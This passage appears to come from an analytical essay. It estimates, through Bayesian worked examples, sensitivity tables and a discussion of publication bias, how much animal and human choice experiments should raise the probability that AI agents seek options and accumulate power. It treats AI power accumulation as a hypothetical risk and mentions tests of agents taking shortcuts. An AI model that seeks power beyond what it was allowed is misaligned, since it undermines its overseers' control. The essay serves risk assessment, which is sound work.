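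Research in a neighbouring field, on whether having a choice helps people learn physical skills, shows how much an apparently solid effect can shrink after a correction for selective publication. *Meta-Analytic Findings of the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments in which some learners chose part of their practice routine and others had to follow those choices. The estimated benefit of choosing was 0.44 standard deviations before the correction and about 0.11 after it. Only the published studies showed a benefit. People could still like choosing even if it doesn't help them learn.

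Selective publication can lower the likelihood ratio of a positive result. Suppose a study finds a preference 80% of the time if the preference is real and 5% of the time if it is not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16. But suppose researchers publish every positive result and only a fifth of the negative ones. About 95% of published studies will be positive if the preference is real, and about 21% if it is not. For a reader who sees only a published positive result and doesn't know how many studies went unpublished, the ratio falls to about 4.6.

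Selective publication affects the experiment with the spare yellow key more than the larger experiments with people, because small effects in a few birds are easier to produce by chance. The worked example could allow for this by raising the probability of the animal findings, given that *L* is false, from 0.6 to 0.7. The findings would then raise the probability of *L* from 40% to only 46%.

### What direct tests would change

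Analogies are most useful when nobody can examine something directly. Archaeologists who found odd marks on ancient Moche pots in Peru could not ask the potters about them. Modern Peruvian potters use similar marks to tell their own pots apart in a shared kiln, which suggests that the Moche did the same. Researchers can test AI agents directly, so analogies with animals and humans are less useful for understanding them.

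Suppose the two-stage test reports a preference for options 80% of the time when an agent has one and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The table compares a reader who ignores the animal evidence with one who takes it into account.

| Test result | Probability of option-seeking, ignoring animals | Including animals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 46% | 50% | 4 points |
| Preference found | 87% | 89% | 2 points |
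| No preference found | 16% | 18% | 2 points |

One test roughly halves the difference the animal evidence makes, and further tests would reduce it more. Existing tests, such as the one in which agents almost never took a useless shortcut, should also lower the starting estimate somewhat. The animal evidence would remain more useful for predicting how agents trained in new ways will behave, because tests of today's agents may not apply to those agents.

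### Which numbers matter most

The result depends on the inputs, so it helps to repeat the calculation with numbers that favour the argument and numbers that don't.

| | Unfavourable | Worked example | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*, before the animal evidence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Animal findings if *L* is true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Animal findings if *L* is false | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Option-seeking if *L* is true | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
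| Option-seeking if *L* is false | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Power accumulation if agents seek options | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Result:** *L*, after the animal evidence | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| **Result:** option-seeking, before and after | 34.0% → 34.4% | 46% → 50% | 55% → 73% |
| **Result:** power accumulation, before and after | 1.70% → 1.72% | 9.2% → 10.0% | 27.5% → 36.6% |

The animal evidence raises the probability of power accumulation by about 9 percentage points with the favourable numbers, but hardly changes it with the unfavourable ones. Changing one input at a time, while keeping the others as in the worked example, shows which inputs cause the difference.

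| Input changed | Rise caused by the animal evidence | Final probability of power accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| *L*, before the animal evidence | 0.6 to 0.8 points | 8.2% to 10.8% |
| Animal findings if *L* is true | 0.8 to 0.9 points | 10.0% to 10.1% |
| Animal findings if *L* is false | 0.2 to 2.1 points | 9.4% to 11.3% |
| Both option-seeking inputs | 0.4 to 1.4 points | 8.0% to 11.0% |
| Power accumulation if agents seek options | 0.2 to 2.0 points | 2.5% to 25.0% |

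The final probability depends mostly on how often option-seeking grows into power accumulation. The choice experiments with animals provide almost no evidence about this.

How much the animal evidence adds depends about equally on that number and on how likely the animal findings would be if *L* were false. Better evidence against the rival explanations for the animals' behaviour would therefore strengthen the argument, but another experiment that doesn't help rule them out would barely help.

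### Double counting and missing limits

Most people know that humans like being in control long before they think about AI. A reader's initial 40% for *L* may therefore already include some of the animal evidence, and applying the full ratio of 1.5 would count that part twice. If the 40% already included all of the evidence, *L* should stay at 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this difficulty, the problem of old evidence. One way around it is to estimate how likely *L* would seem to someone who had never heard that animals or people like to choose.

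Imitation also makes double counting easy. If a language model learns ambition from novels, human drives have affected the model, but this isn't evidence that optimisation produces a liking for control. The effect of imitation belongs in the estimate of how likely option-seeking is if *L* is false, and shouldn't also raise the probability of *L*.

The worked example also uses the biological evidence selectively. It includes the evidence from animals and people that raises the probability of option-seeking, but ignores research on people that suggests limits, such as the finding that gaining autonomy reduces the desire for power. If that research lowered the estimated chance that option-seeking grows into power accumulation from 20% to 18.4%, it would cancel the whole rise in the final probability. If it lowered that chance to one in six, the final probability would be 8.3%, below the 9.2%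 the reader started with.

Other findings could raise the estimated chance that AI agents will accumulate power, since a large minority of people paid for power over strangers, and AI agents may not share human limits. Overall, the evidence from animals and people could still make this seem slightly less likely.
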